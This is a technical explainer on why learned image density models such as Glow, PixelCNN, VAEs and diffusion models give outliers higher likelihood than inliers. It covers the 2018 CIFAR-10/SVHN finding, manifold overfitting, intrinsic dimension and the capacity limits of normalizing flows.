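# Why Learned Density Models Assign High Likelihood to Outliers, and the Role of Capacity in Outlier Detection

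## What density models are expected to do with outliers, and what they do

Outlier detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a system's training data. It is also called novelty detection, anomaly detection or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Engineers want it because a neural network that classifies ordinary photographs well will still return an answer, often a confident one, for something quite unlike them. One natural approach uses a density model, which learns from examples how probable each possible input is. The model should assign high probability to inputs from the training distribution (inliers) and low probability to inputs from elsewhere (outliers). Since 2018 researchers have known that density models of images often assign higher probability to outliers than to inliers.

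### Density, mass and likelihood

When data are continuous, the probability of any one exact value is zero. A density model therefore gives each point a density, which is the probability per unit of volume around that point. Probability mass is the chance that a sample falls in a region, found by adding up the density over that region. The total mass is always 1, but the density at a point can be any non-negative number. Density also depends on the units, so switching from millimetres to metres multiplies every density along a line by 1,000.

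A region can have high probability density but contain little of the probability mass. For example, a distribution on a line could spread 99.9% of its mass evenly over an interval of length 10, and the other 0.1% evenly over a separate interval of length 0.0001. The density is about 0.1 in the long interval and 0.001/0.0001 = 10 in the short one. The short interval is therefore about a hundred times as dense, but only about one sample in a thousand lands there.

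In this literature the likelihood of an input is simply the density (or, for discrete data, the probability) that a model gives to it. Papers usually report its logarithm. Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model's parameters θ to raise the average log-density of the training examples. With unlimited data this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the true distribution p* and the model p_θ:

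$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{H}(p^*)$$

The last term is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on θ, so only the average log-density matters. A model's fit is usually measured by its held-out likelihood, which is the same average over inliers not used in training.

That average is taken over inliers only, so any pressure to lower the density elsewhere comes from the requirement that the total mass stay at 1. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, give this as the reason for expecting outliers to score low, because if training raises the density on the data, the density has to fall somewhere else. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a constraint on total mass, while a detector scores points by their density.

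### The detection rule

The rule itself takes one line. Choose a threshold τ and flag x as an outlier if

$$\log p_\theta(x) < \tau.$$

Inliers alone are enough to set τ, for instance at the value that 5% of held-out inliers fall below. Much of the rule's appeal is that nobody has to guess what the outliers will look like.

The idea goes back at least to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), which treated novel input as an important source of error in trained networks and studied how the reliability of a network's output varies with the novelty of its input. It also tested a numerical procedure for scoring novelty, using the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as an example. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the "normal" states of a system and used a threshold to detect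 epileptic seizures in a medical recording. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites Bishop for the proposal to refuse a prediction wherever the density is too low, a rule that the 2018 paper put in doubt.

A small artificial data set shows the rule working. Let the inliers be single numbers in two equally large clusters, one centred at −3 and the other at +3, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3. Let the outlier be the number 0. The true density is

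$$p^*(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(x;-3,\,0.3^2) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(x;3,\,0.3^2).$$

The true density is about 0.66 at the centre of either cluster. At the point 0, ten standard deviations from both centres, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²². If the threshold is the density two standard deviations from a centre (a natural log-density of −2.41), the rule wrongly rejects about 4.6% of inliers and correctly rejects the point 0 by a wide margin. A density detector that fails on these data must therefore have learned the distribution badly. That conclusion is harder to draw when a detector fails on photographs, because their true density is unknown.

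Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen inlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outlier. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. A value well below 0.5 means the detector separates the two groups but tends to give outliers the higher scores.

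### Families of density model

A normalizing flow turns simple noise z, usually Gaussian, into a data point x through an invertible map. Anyone can run the map backwards from a given x and compute its density exactly:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around x. Researchers have used flows such as Glow, RealNVP and ResFlow on images.

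An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of pixel values and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood is the product of these conditional probabilities and is again exact. PixelCNN is the relevant example here.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a latent code, usually much smaller than the data, and a decoder network turns the code into a distribution over possible inputs. Adding up the contributions of every code that could have produced x is impractical, so a VAE typically gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) gives this drawback as a reason for preferring flows.

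A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to the data. It generates samples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The trained network also defines a deterministic path between noise and data, in effect a continuous-time flow, so it too has a computable likelihood, though some papers use a lower bound. Flow matching learns a continuous-time flow more directly, by training a network to predict the direction of travel from noise to data.

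An energy-based model assigns each input x a number E(x), called its energy, and the model's density at x is proportional to e^(−E(x)). The constant of proportionality is usually too hard to compute, but ranking inputs by density does not require it.

### The 2018 discovery

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on one image dataset and compared the likelihoods it gave to held-out images from that dataset and to same-sized images from another. In one experiment, they trained on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, and tested on SVHN, house numbers from Google Street View. In another, they trained on Fashion-MNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on MNIST's handwritten digits. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in an image, so lower figures mean higher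 likelihood.

The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images, 3.464 on held-out CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN. The Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.902 on its training images, 2.958 on held-out clothing images and 1.833 on digits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap between held-out CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in density. The gap between training and held-out CIFAR-10 images is under 0.08 bits per dimension, so overfitting is far too small to explain the result.

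The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so the difference in averages did not come from a few extreme images. The same shift appeared with PixelCNN and with a VAE. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to its own data. One trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN than to its own data, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred categories). Stopping training early would not have helped, because the curves for CIFAR-10 and SVHN never crossed during training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the results.

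The reversal had a direction, however. A Glow trained on SVHN did not prefer CIFAR-10.

Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in the same year. Two other groups at the time found that PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, was an unreliable outlier detector.

### The reversal in later models

Image models have improved a great deal since then, but the reversal persists. Kamkari and colleagues measured it for a normalizing flow and a diffusion model, and Kim and Yoon measured it for ResFlow. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) measured it for another diffusion model in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured it for a flow-matching model in *The Signal in the Noise*. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood, with the training collection named first and the outliers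 second.

| Model | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.987 | – | 0.391 | 0.073 |
| Diffusion, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.996 | – | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| Diffusion, Heng and colleagues | 0.091 | 0.990 | 0.105 | 0.574 | – |
| ResFlow, Kim and Yoon | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.016 | 0.635 | 0.880 |
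| Flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.179 | 0.496 | – |

A score of 0.063 means that a held-out CIFAR-10 image gets a higher likelihood than an image of a house number in about 6 of 100 random pairings. Reversing the rule, so that high likelihood counts as suspicious, would raise that score to 0.937. But it would also lower the score of the same research group's flow from 0.987 to 0.013 when the training data are house numbers and the outliers are CIFAR-10 images, so a practitioner would have to know beforehand which kind of outlier to expect.

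The first three columns agree closely across four research groups and several architectures, but the other two do not. CIFAR-10 against faces stays near chance, and Fashion-MNIST against MNIST ranges from 0.073 to 0.880. Kim and Yoon enlarged the greyscale images to 32 × 32 and copied them into three colour channels, so it is hard to tell whether ResFlow or the image preparation corrected the ordering. Kamkari and colleagues give clearer evidence that the outcome depends on the model as well as the pair of data sets. With Fashion-MNIST as training data and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, as outliers, they got 0.085 from their flow and 0.952 from their diffusion model.

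Energy-based models differ most. The three that Heng and colleagues list score 0.63, 0.83 and 0.91 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, all better than chance. The weakest of the three scored only 0.50 against CIFAR-100 and 0.48 against a collection of textures, so its likelihoods don't detect outliers reliably either.

A newer architecture alone does not seem to fix the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a transformer-based diffusion model, can also fail catastrophically at detecting outliers. The type of data seems to matter more. Kamkari and colleagues note that the problem is not limited to images, but *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as rare in tables of recorded measurements.

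### Simpler images, and images the models never draw

The reversal mostly favours simpler data, and any explanation has to account for that. Models assign higher likelihood to house numbers on plain backgrounds than to photographs of animals, and to digits than to clothing. In the extreme case, Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of a single uniform colour got the highest likelihood of all from their CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Simpler inliers also get higher likelihoods. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 photographs with the highest likelihoods were plain ones with constant backgrounds, and images that compressed to smaller files tended to have higher likelihoods.

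The same team ran what is probably the clearest test, because it holds the subject matter fixed. They checked whether a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage and so shows the same animals and vehicles. It does when the damage adds detail, with an AUROC of 1.00 for Gaussian noise. When the damage removes detail, the model tends to rate the damaged images higher, and the AUROC falls to 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. Unfamiliar content cannot explain this difference. The trend does not always hold, though, since Omniglot characters are simpler than clothing, yet Kamkari's diffusion model easily detected them.

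The models also do not generate the outliers to which they assign such high likelihoods. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST generates clothing and not digits, even though Kamkari and colleagues found that it assigns notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to MNIST images. This is possible because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. The short interval in the earlier example had a hundred times the density of the long one but produced only one sample in a thousand, and a narrower interval could have had an even higher density while producing fewer samples. Samples constrain only probability mass. If someone inspects 10,000 generated images and finds no digits, the model's mass on digits is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but its density there could still have any value.

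## Support, data manifold and learned density

Researchers often describe outliers as inputs "outside the support" of the training distribution. The phrase has an exact meaning for the data but only a loose one for a trained model. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, define the support of a distribution P as the intersection of all closed sets that have probability 1:

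$$\mathrm{supp}(P)=\bigcap\,\{C : C \text{ closed},\ P(C)=1\}$$

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability mass. A point is in the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability.

### Support and effective support

The support of the two Gaussian clusters at −3 and +3 is the entire line, including the outlier at 0, because a Gaussian density never reaches zero. To exclude the outlier, we need an effective support, the region where the density exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold used earlier, the effective support runs from −3.6 to −2.4 and from 2.4 to 3.6, which leaves out 0.

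Raising the threshold shrinks the effective support to a region of high density, which may hold very little mass. In the earlier example of a long interval and a very short one, the support consists of both intervals, but a threshold of 1 keeps only the short one, which holds 0.1% of the mass. The data manifold, by contrast, is a surface, or a set of surfaces, near which the data lie. It is purely geometric, so a point can be on it and still be very improbable.

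A data point can be outside the support of the data distribution. For example, if a thermometer only reports values between −40 and 85 degrees, a reading of 200 is outside the support. Most density models, however, assign positive density everywhere. A flow's density is a Gaussian density times a volume factor, and both are positive for every x. A VAE with a Gaussian decoder spreads some density over the whole space, however small its latent code is. An energy-based model gives positive density to any input with finite energy. For these models, "outside the support" can only mean that an input's density is below some threshold.

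A model that assigns positive density everywhere can still detect outliers, because a density of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at an outlier works as well as zero. Detection depends on whether training pushes the density down far enough where outliers fall.

### How many dimensions images have

According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data from natural processes lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. Pixels chosen at random almost never form a recognisable picture, so pictures must occupy a tiny part of the space. A real picture remains a picture after a slight change in contrast or brightness, so that part is connected, at least locally. However, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that image classes often lie on disconnected surfaces with different dimensions.

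Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows as r^d. Let r_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate d̂ at that image comes from the average gap in log-distance between the k-th neighbour and the closer ones:

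$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\log r_k-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log r_j$$

In high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance, which makes the gap small and the estimate large. The estimate depends on k, the number of neighbours used.

| Collection | Values per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
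| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The commonly quoted figures of 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10 come from the last column. Pope and colleagues checked their method on dog images from a generator with ten variable inputs and got estimates close to 10. The method does much worse when the true dimension is higher. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, applied it to artificial images known to have 100 degrees of freedom and got estimates between 34 and 40.

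Their own method uses a diffusion model. At points just off the surface, the log-density rises fastest towards the surface, so the directions of steepest rise span the off-surface dimensions. Subtracting the number of these dimensions from the total gives the dimension of the surface. This gave 100 and 98 for the two sets of 100-dimensional images. For MNIST, the estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, while the neighbour method gave 13 or 14. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, supports the higher estimates, because its error was still falling steeply at about 14 latent dimensions and levelled off near 152. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar estimate for MNIST, though with a closely related method.

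Estimates of intrinsic dimension vary just as widely in other comparisons. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates from eight methods, ranging from about 8 to 85 for the digit 1. For photographs of a sculpted face that vary only in two camera angles and the lighting, the estimates range from 3.5 to 26, when the answer should be 3. Dimension is hard to estimate partly because it depends on scale, as *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) explains. A rope looks like a one-dimensional curve from far away and a three-dimensional solid close up.

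So the figures of 13 and 26 could be several times too low. But even with an estimate of 152 for MNIST, the data barely vary in 632 of the 784 dimensions.

### Why data on a surface have no ordinary density

Suppose all the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in a plane. A strip of width w around the segment contains all the mass and has area w, so its average density is 1/w, which grows without limit as the strip narrows. No finite density in the plane can describe the data, because the segment has zero area and any density integrates to zero over it. The data do have a density per unit of length along the segment, but it cannot be compared with a density per unit of area.

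Maximum likelihood is usually justified as minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. This justification holds only if the data have a density of the same kind as the model's. When the data lie exactly on a surface and the model's density fills the surrounding space, the divergence is infinite for every such model. The likelihood still changes with the model, but it no longer measures the distance between the model and the data.

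### Manifold overfitting

A short calculation shows what likelihood rewards instead. Let the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in D-dimensional space. Let the model have density q(u) at position u along the surface, and let it spread its mass as a Gaussian of standard deviation s in each of the D − d off-surface directions. If s is small compared with the curvature of the surface, then at a point on the surface

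$$\log p(x)\approx\log q(u)+(D-d)\log\frac1s-\frac{D-d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Each halving of s adds (D − d) log 2 to the log-likelihood of every data point, regardless of the distribution q along the surface. With D = 3,072 and d = 26, that is 3,046 × 0.693, or about 2,111 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). If the true dimension of CIFAR-10 were 260, the gain would still be about 1,949 nats.

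A wrong q lowers the average log-likelihood by a fixed amount, while narrowing the model's density can raise it without limit. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with data that take the value −1 with probability 0.3 and +1 with probability 0.7. A model made of two narrowGaussians centred on these values might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead. The wrong weights lower the average log-likelihood by 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58 nats per example, but halving the width of both Gaussians raises it by log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The wrong model at half the width therefore has a higher likelihood than the right model at the original width.

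They call this manifold overfitting and proved a general version of it. Let M be a d-dimensional surface with d < D, and let P† be any distribution with a continuous, positive density along M. Then there is a sequence of densities p₁, p₂, … on the full space such that:

- the distributions with densities p_t converge to P†;
- p_t(x) → ∞ at every point x of M;
- p_t(x) → 0 at every point x outside M and its boundary.

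The proof adds Gaussian noise to P† and lets the noise shrink. P† must lie on the same surface as the data distribution but need not otherwise resemble it. The 2022 proof required the surface to be analytic (locally described by power series), and the 2024 survey extended the result to any smooth surface.

Dai and Wipf (*Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, 2019) had already found the same problem in VAEs. They showed that a smaller decoder variance can always improve the training objective, so optimizing it drives the variance towards zero. In that limit the VAE reconstructs every data point perfectly, so it has learned the surface the data lie on, but it may still have the wrong distribution on that surface.

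These theorems show that a model can reach unlimited likelihood with the wrong distribution, but not that training will produce such a model. At any fixed width, the correct q still has the highest likelihood. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues offer some evidence that training can produce the wrong distribution in practice. They trained an energy-based model on points around a circle, most of them on the right-hand side. The model concentrated its density on the circle but put the highest density at the top. When they first used an autoencoder to compress the data to its lower dimension, a second energy-based model correctly put the highest density on the right.

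They also tried this two-step approach on images and compared the generated pictures with real ones by FID score, where lower means more similar. On MNIST, a VAE with about 412,000 parameters scored 197, and one with twice as many scored 184. Adding a small energy-based model on the compressed data lowered the score to 74 with only 416,000 parameters in total, so a shortage of parameters was clearly not the main problem. However, FID measures sample quality, and a model can generate good samples and still rank outliers badly.

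Manifold overfitting is also hard to notice because held-out inliers lie on the same surface as the training data, so their likelihood rises too. Memorisation instead concentrates density on individual training points and lowers the likelihood of held-out data. The small likelihood gap between training and held-out images in the 2018 Glow experiments is therefore evidence against memorisation, but not against manifold overfitting.

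### What this implies for outliers

In the sequence the theorem describes, the density off the surface falls to zero. A model that followed this sequence would detect off-surface outliers very well, no matter how badly it ranked the inliers. So pure manifold overfitting cannot explain why images of house numbers score higher than images of animals and vehicles.

As Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out in the survey, the likelihood also grows without limit if the model concentrates on a larger surface that contains the data's surface. This could explain high likelihoods for outliers that lie on the larger surface. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model concentrated on a 500-dimensional surface that included house numbers as well as animals and vehicles. Each halving of the density's width around that surface would still add about 1,783 nats to the log-likelihood of a training image, and this gain would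 not depend on excluding the house numbers.

The width could also vary from place to place. With 3,046 off-surface directions, making the model 1% narrower in one region raises its density there by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³, for the same q. Differences of that size could easily outweigh any difference in how common the images are. Nobody has shown that either effect accounts for the 2018 results, but both are compatible with the mathematics.

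### The limit set by whole-number pixels

Real pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which stops the likelihood from growing forever. A model of discrete values assigns probabilities, and since no probability exceeds 1, the log-likelihood cannot exceed 0. Continuous models usually train on pixel values with added uniform noise u, one pixel step wide. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\mathbb E_u[\log p(x+u)]\le\log\int p(x+u)\,du=\log P(x)\le 0,$$

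where P(x) is the model's probability mass in the small cube belonging to image x. Once the width is down to about one pixel step, further narrowing brings no benefit. There are eight halvings between the full range of 256 levels and a single step, so for CIFAR-10 the total incentive is finite, at roughly 16,900 nats per image.

The Glow model in the 2018 study was far from this limit of infinite likelihood. Its held-out score of 3.464 bits per dimension is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 2^3.464 ≈ 11 of the 256 levels for each value. Training still favored a narrower distribution, but on a smaller scale.

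Two further results suggest that manifold overfitting is not necessary for the reversal. *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) notes that manifold overfitting cannot occur in models of discrete pixels. PixelCNN is normally such a model, yet it gave house numbers the higher likelihood in 2018. Diffusion models also show the reversal, even though they can learn the correct distribution on a surface.

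A model's density can be badly behaved even when the model learns the distribution correctly. The 2024 survey includes a proof that if a sequence of full-dimensional models converges to a distribution on a surface, their densities must grow without limit on or near that surface, however the models were trained. A penalty added to the training objective cannot prevent this growth unless it also prevents the model from learning the distribution.

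### Estimating the surface or the support directly

If a single density mixes up distance from the surface with probability along it, one remedy is to estimate the two separately. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020) built a flow that does this in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*. The flow pads a short vector u with zeros and passes it through an invertible map to produce a point in the full space. It is called injective because different vectors always give different points, though these points fill only a surface. To evaluate an input x, the flow runs the map backwards, discards the off-surface coordinates and runs the map forwards again to get a point x′ on the surface. This gives two numbers, the reconstruction error ‖x − x′‖ and the density at x′ along the surface.

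This flow's reconstruction error is zero only if x is on the learned surface, so a nonzero error identifies an off-surface point. A detector needs this error as well as the density, because a distant point may project onto a very probable x′, but the method provides no rule for weighing the two. The learned surface may also extend past the data, and an outlier on that extension has no reconstruction error. Ordinary autoencoders have the further weakness that they can perfectly reconstruct some points off the data's surface.

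Likelihood alone cannot train an injective flow. Brehmer and Cranmer illustrate this with data spread along a vertical line and a model confined to a line of adjustable angle. If the model's line turns horizontal, every data point projects onto the same point, where the model can assign arbitrarily high density. They therefore fit the surface (the line in this example) by reconstruction error and use likelihood only for the density along it. Sorrenson, Draxler and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows*, also found that training can diverge when a model learns the surface and the density together, and devised a stable objective.

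Some evidence suggests that injective flows help with outlier detection. *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (2021) reports that an injective flow trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned higher likelihood to clothing than to MNIST digits, the reverse of Glow's ordering. But results on this pair of datasets also vary widely among ordinary models, so this is weak evidence that injective flows solve the problem in general.

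Another approach is to add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the training data. The noisy data fill the whole space and have a true density, and the model gains nothing by becoming narrower than σ. A result known as Tweedie's formula then gives the best estimate of the clean point behind a noisy input x:

$$\hat x = x+\sigma^2\nabla\log p_\sigma(x)$$

When σ is small and x is close to the surface, the correction points to the nearest part of the surface and its length approximates the distance to it. A detector could use that length to reject off-surface points. In 3,072 dimensions, however, noisy images lie about 55σ from the clean ones, so the model has to extrapolate for an outlier much further away.

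Noise has also been less effective in practice than the theory suggests. In *Denoising Deep Generative Models*, adding noise improved a flow's FID score on MNIST from 137 to 103, but the correction step did not improve it further. On CIFAR-10, neither noise nor correction moved the score from about 223. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suspect that the noisy density is still too sharply peaked to learn well.

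A one-class support vector machine does without a density altogether and learns a boundary around the data. It accepts x if

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)\ge\rho,$$

where k measures the similarity between x and a training point x_i, and training sets the weights α_i and the cutoff ρ. The user chooses the largest fraction of training points that may fall outside, say 5%. With a Gaussian similarity function, the method rejects any point far from all the training data. It accepts points slightly off the surface, because it estimates a region with some thickness and has no notion of the surface itself.

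The thickness of the region depends on the width of the similarity function. A function that is too narrow breaks the region into islands around the training points, and one that is too wide fills the gaps between clusters. On raw pixels, a wide function also favours plain images. For example, the average of a set of photographs is a featureless blur, but its mean squared distance to the photographs is half the mean squared distance between two photographs picked at random.

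## Models that cannot empty the regions between the data

Density models can also assign too much density to the gaps between clusters, and the usual explanation is that they lack capacity. A model that cannot represent a low density in some region will give any outlier there a high likelihood. Whether this explains the reversal on images depends on what kind of capacity is missing and on where the outliers lie.

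### What capacity means

Researchers use the word for several different limits:

- the family of densities that a model can represent with some setting of its parameters (a single Gaussian, for instance, has only one peak);
- the steepness of the model's map from noise to data, measured by its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the map can increase the distance between two points;
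- the topology of the supports it can produce, such as whether a support can come in two separate pieces;
- the effective capacity, meaning the densities that training actually reaches.

A model can have a lot of one of these and little of another. A flow with millions of parameters may still be unable to split its support into disconnected pieces, and training may never reach the true density even when the model family contains it.

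### One Gaussian on two clusters

A single Gaussian is too simple to model the two clusters at −3 and +3. Maximum likelihood gives it the mean of the data, 0, and their variance, 3² + 0.3² = 9.09. The fitted density is 0.132 at the empty midpoint and 0.081 at a cluster centre, so an outlier at 0 scores 1.6 times as high as an inlier at a centre. The density peaks at 0, so no inlier can score higher than this outlier, and the AUROC is 0.

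A mixture of two Gaussians, fitted to enough data, assigns a density of about 2.6 × 10⁻²² at the midpoint and 0.66 at a centre. The data and the training rule are the same as before, so the difference is due only to the model family.

More data would not help the single Gaussian. Comparing its training and held-out likelihoods would not reveal the fault either, because both settle at about −2.52 nats per example. The fault is visible only when the Gaussian is compared with a better model, such as the mixture, which reaches −0.91.

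### Why maximum likelihood covers the gap

The single Gaussian could have fitted only one cluster. With mean 3 and standard deviation 0.3, it would give half the data a high log-density, but the other half would be 20 standard deviations away. The average log-density would be about −100 nats, far below the −2.52 of the broad Gaussian.

The KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimises explains this preference:

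$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\int p^*(x)\,\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx$$

The logarithm grows without limit as the model's density approaches zero where data exist. In empty regions p* is zero, so the integrand is zero whatever density the model has there. Mass in these regions therefore raises the loss only by leaving less mass for the data. If a model puts a fraction ε of its mass in empty regions and is otherwise correct, its density on the data is multiplied by 1 − ε, which raises the loss by −log(1 − ε) nats per example, or about 0.01 nats for ε = 1%.

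Baruah (2025), in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, calls this divergence mass-covering and contrasts it with the reverse, KL(p_θ‖p*), which is mode-seeking. The reverse divergence is about 18 nats for the broad Gaussian and 0.69 nats for the narrow one on a single cluster, so minimizing it would select the narrow one. The two divergences have different minimizers only because the family is too small to contain the true density. If the family did contain it, both divergences would have their minimum there.

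The small likelihood penalty for misplaced mass does not by itself produce a reversal. If the misplaced 1% spreads evenly between −2 and 2, its density is 0.0025, far below the detection threshold of about 0.09. To raise that whole interval to the threshold, the model would have to misplace about a quarter of its mass, which would lower the average log-likelihood by roughly 0.3 nats per example. Training would strongly push a flexible model to correct an error that large. Maximum likelihood training can therefore leave a low-density bridge between clusters, but a high-density bridge requires either a model too limited to remove it or a region of very small volume.

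### Splitting the support

Normalizing flows have a limit of this kind because a flow's map is continuous in both directions, so it can stretch and bend space but not tear it. Such a map, called a homeomorphism, preserves the number of separate pieces and holes. The support of Gaussian noise is the whole space, which is one piece. If the data fill two separate intervals, no flow that starts from Gaussian noise can match their support exactly.

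A near match might be good enough, so Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, asked what it would require. They used the bi-Lipschitz constant of a map f, which is the smallest M ≥ 1 for which

$$\frac1M\|z-z'\|\le\|f(z)-f(z')\|\le M\|z-z'\|$$

for every pair of noise points z and z′. A large M means that the map or its inverse is very steep somewhere. They proved that if the supports of the noise and the data are not homeomorphic, a sequence of maps can bring the model's distribution ever closer to the data's only if M grows without limit. "Closer" here means weak convergence, which all the standard training objectives imply, so the result does not depend on how the model learns. A corollary covers data that merely come close to having a support of the wrong shape. The two Gaussian clusters are an example: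 strictly speaking their support is the whole line, but nearly all their mass is in two short intervals.

These results restrict a flow only if M is bounded, as it is in ResFlow. Each ResFlow layer adds a correction whose Lipschitz constant is at most κ < 1, so with L layers M cannot exceed 1/(1 − κ)^L. In two-dimensional tests by Cornish and colleagues, a 10-layer ResFlow visibly placed mass outside the data's support, and a 100-layer one placed less there. Most other flows have no built-in bound on M and can in principle approximate such data as closely as desired.

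Schönlieb and Iske (2026), however, proved in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that for any density and any tolerance, some map with a finite bi-Lipschitz constant turns Gaussian noise into a distribution within that tolerance, though the constant may have to rise as the tolerance shrinks. They measured the error by the L¹ distance, the total absolute difference between the two densities. A small L¹ distance limits how much mass is in the wrong place, but not how high the density is at a single outlier.

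### How steep the map must be

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, put a number on the steepness. Let the data be a mixture of two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂, the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and weights λ and 1 − λ. Any map g that turns standard Gaussian noise into exactly this mixture satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g)\ge\sigma\exp\!\left[\frac{\|m_2-m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2}-\frac{(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda))^2}{2}\right]$$

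where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For the two clusters, σ = 0.3, the means are 6 apart and λ = ½, so the bound is 0.3 × e⁵⁰, or about 1.6 × 10²¹. No practical network is likely to have a slope that large.

In one dimension, the model's density at a point equals the noise density at the matching noise point, divided by the slope of the map there. By symmetry, the midpoint comes from the centre of the noise, where the density is 0.399. The slope there has to be about 1.6 × 10²¹ to bring the model's density at the midpoint down to 2.6 × 10⁻²².

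Detecting outliers is much less demanding than matching the data distribution exactly. The table shows roughly what a model with a limited slope can achieve if its slope stays at the limit across the gap.

| Largest slope allowed | Density at the midpoint | Mass between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.2% |
| 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻²² | 0.04% (the true value) |

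Even a slope of 10 puts the outlier below the detection threshold. The table also shows that raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 improves the average log-density by only about 0.015 nats, so there is little incentive to make the slope any steeper.

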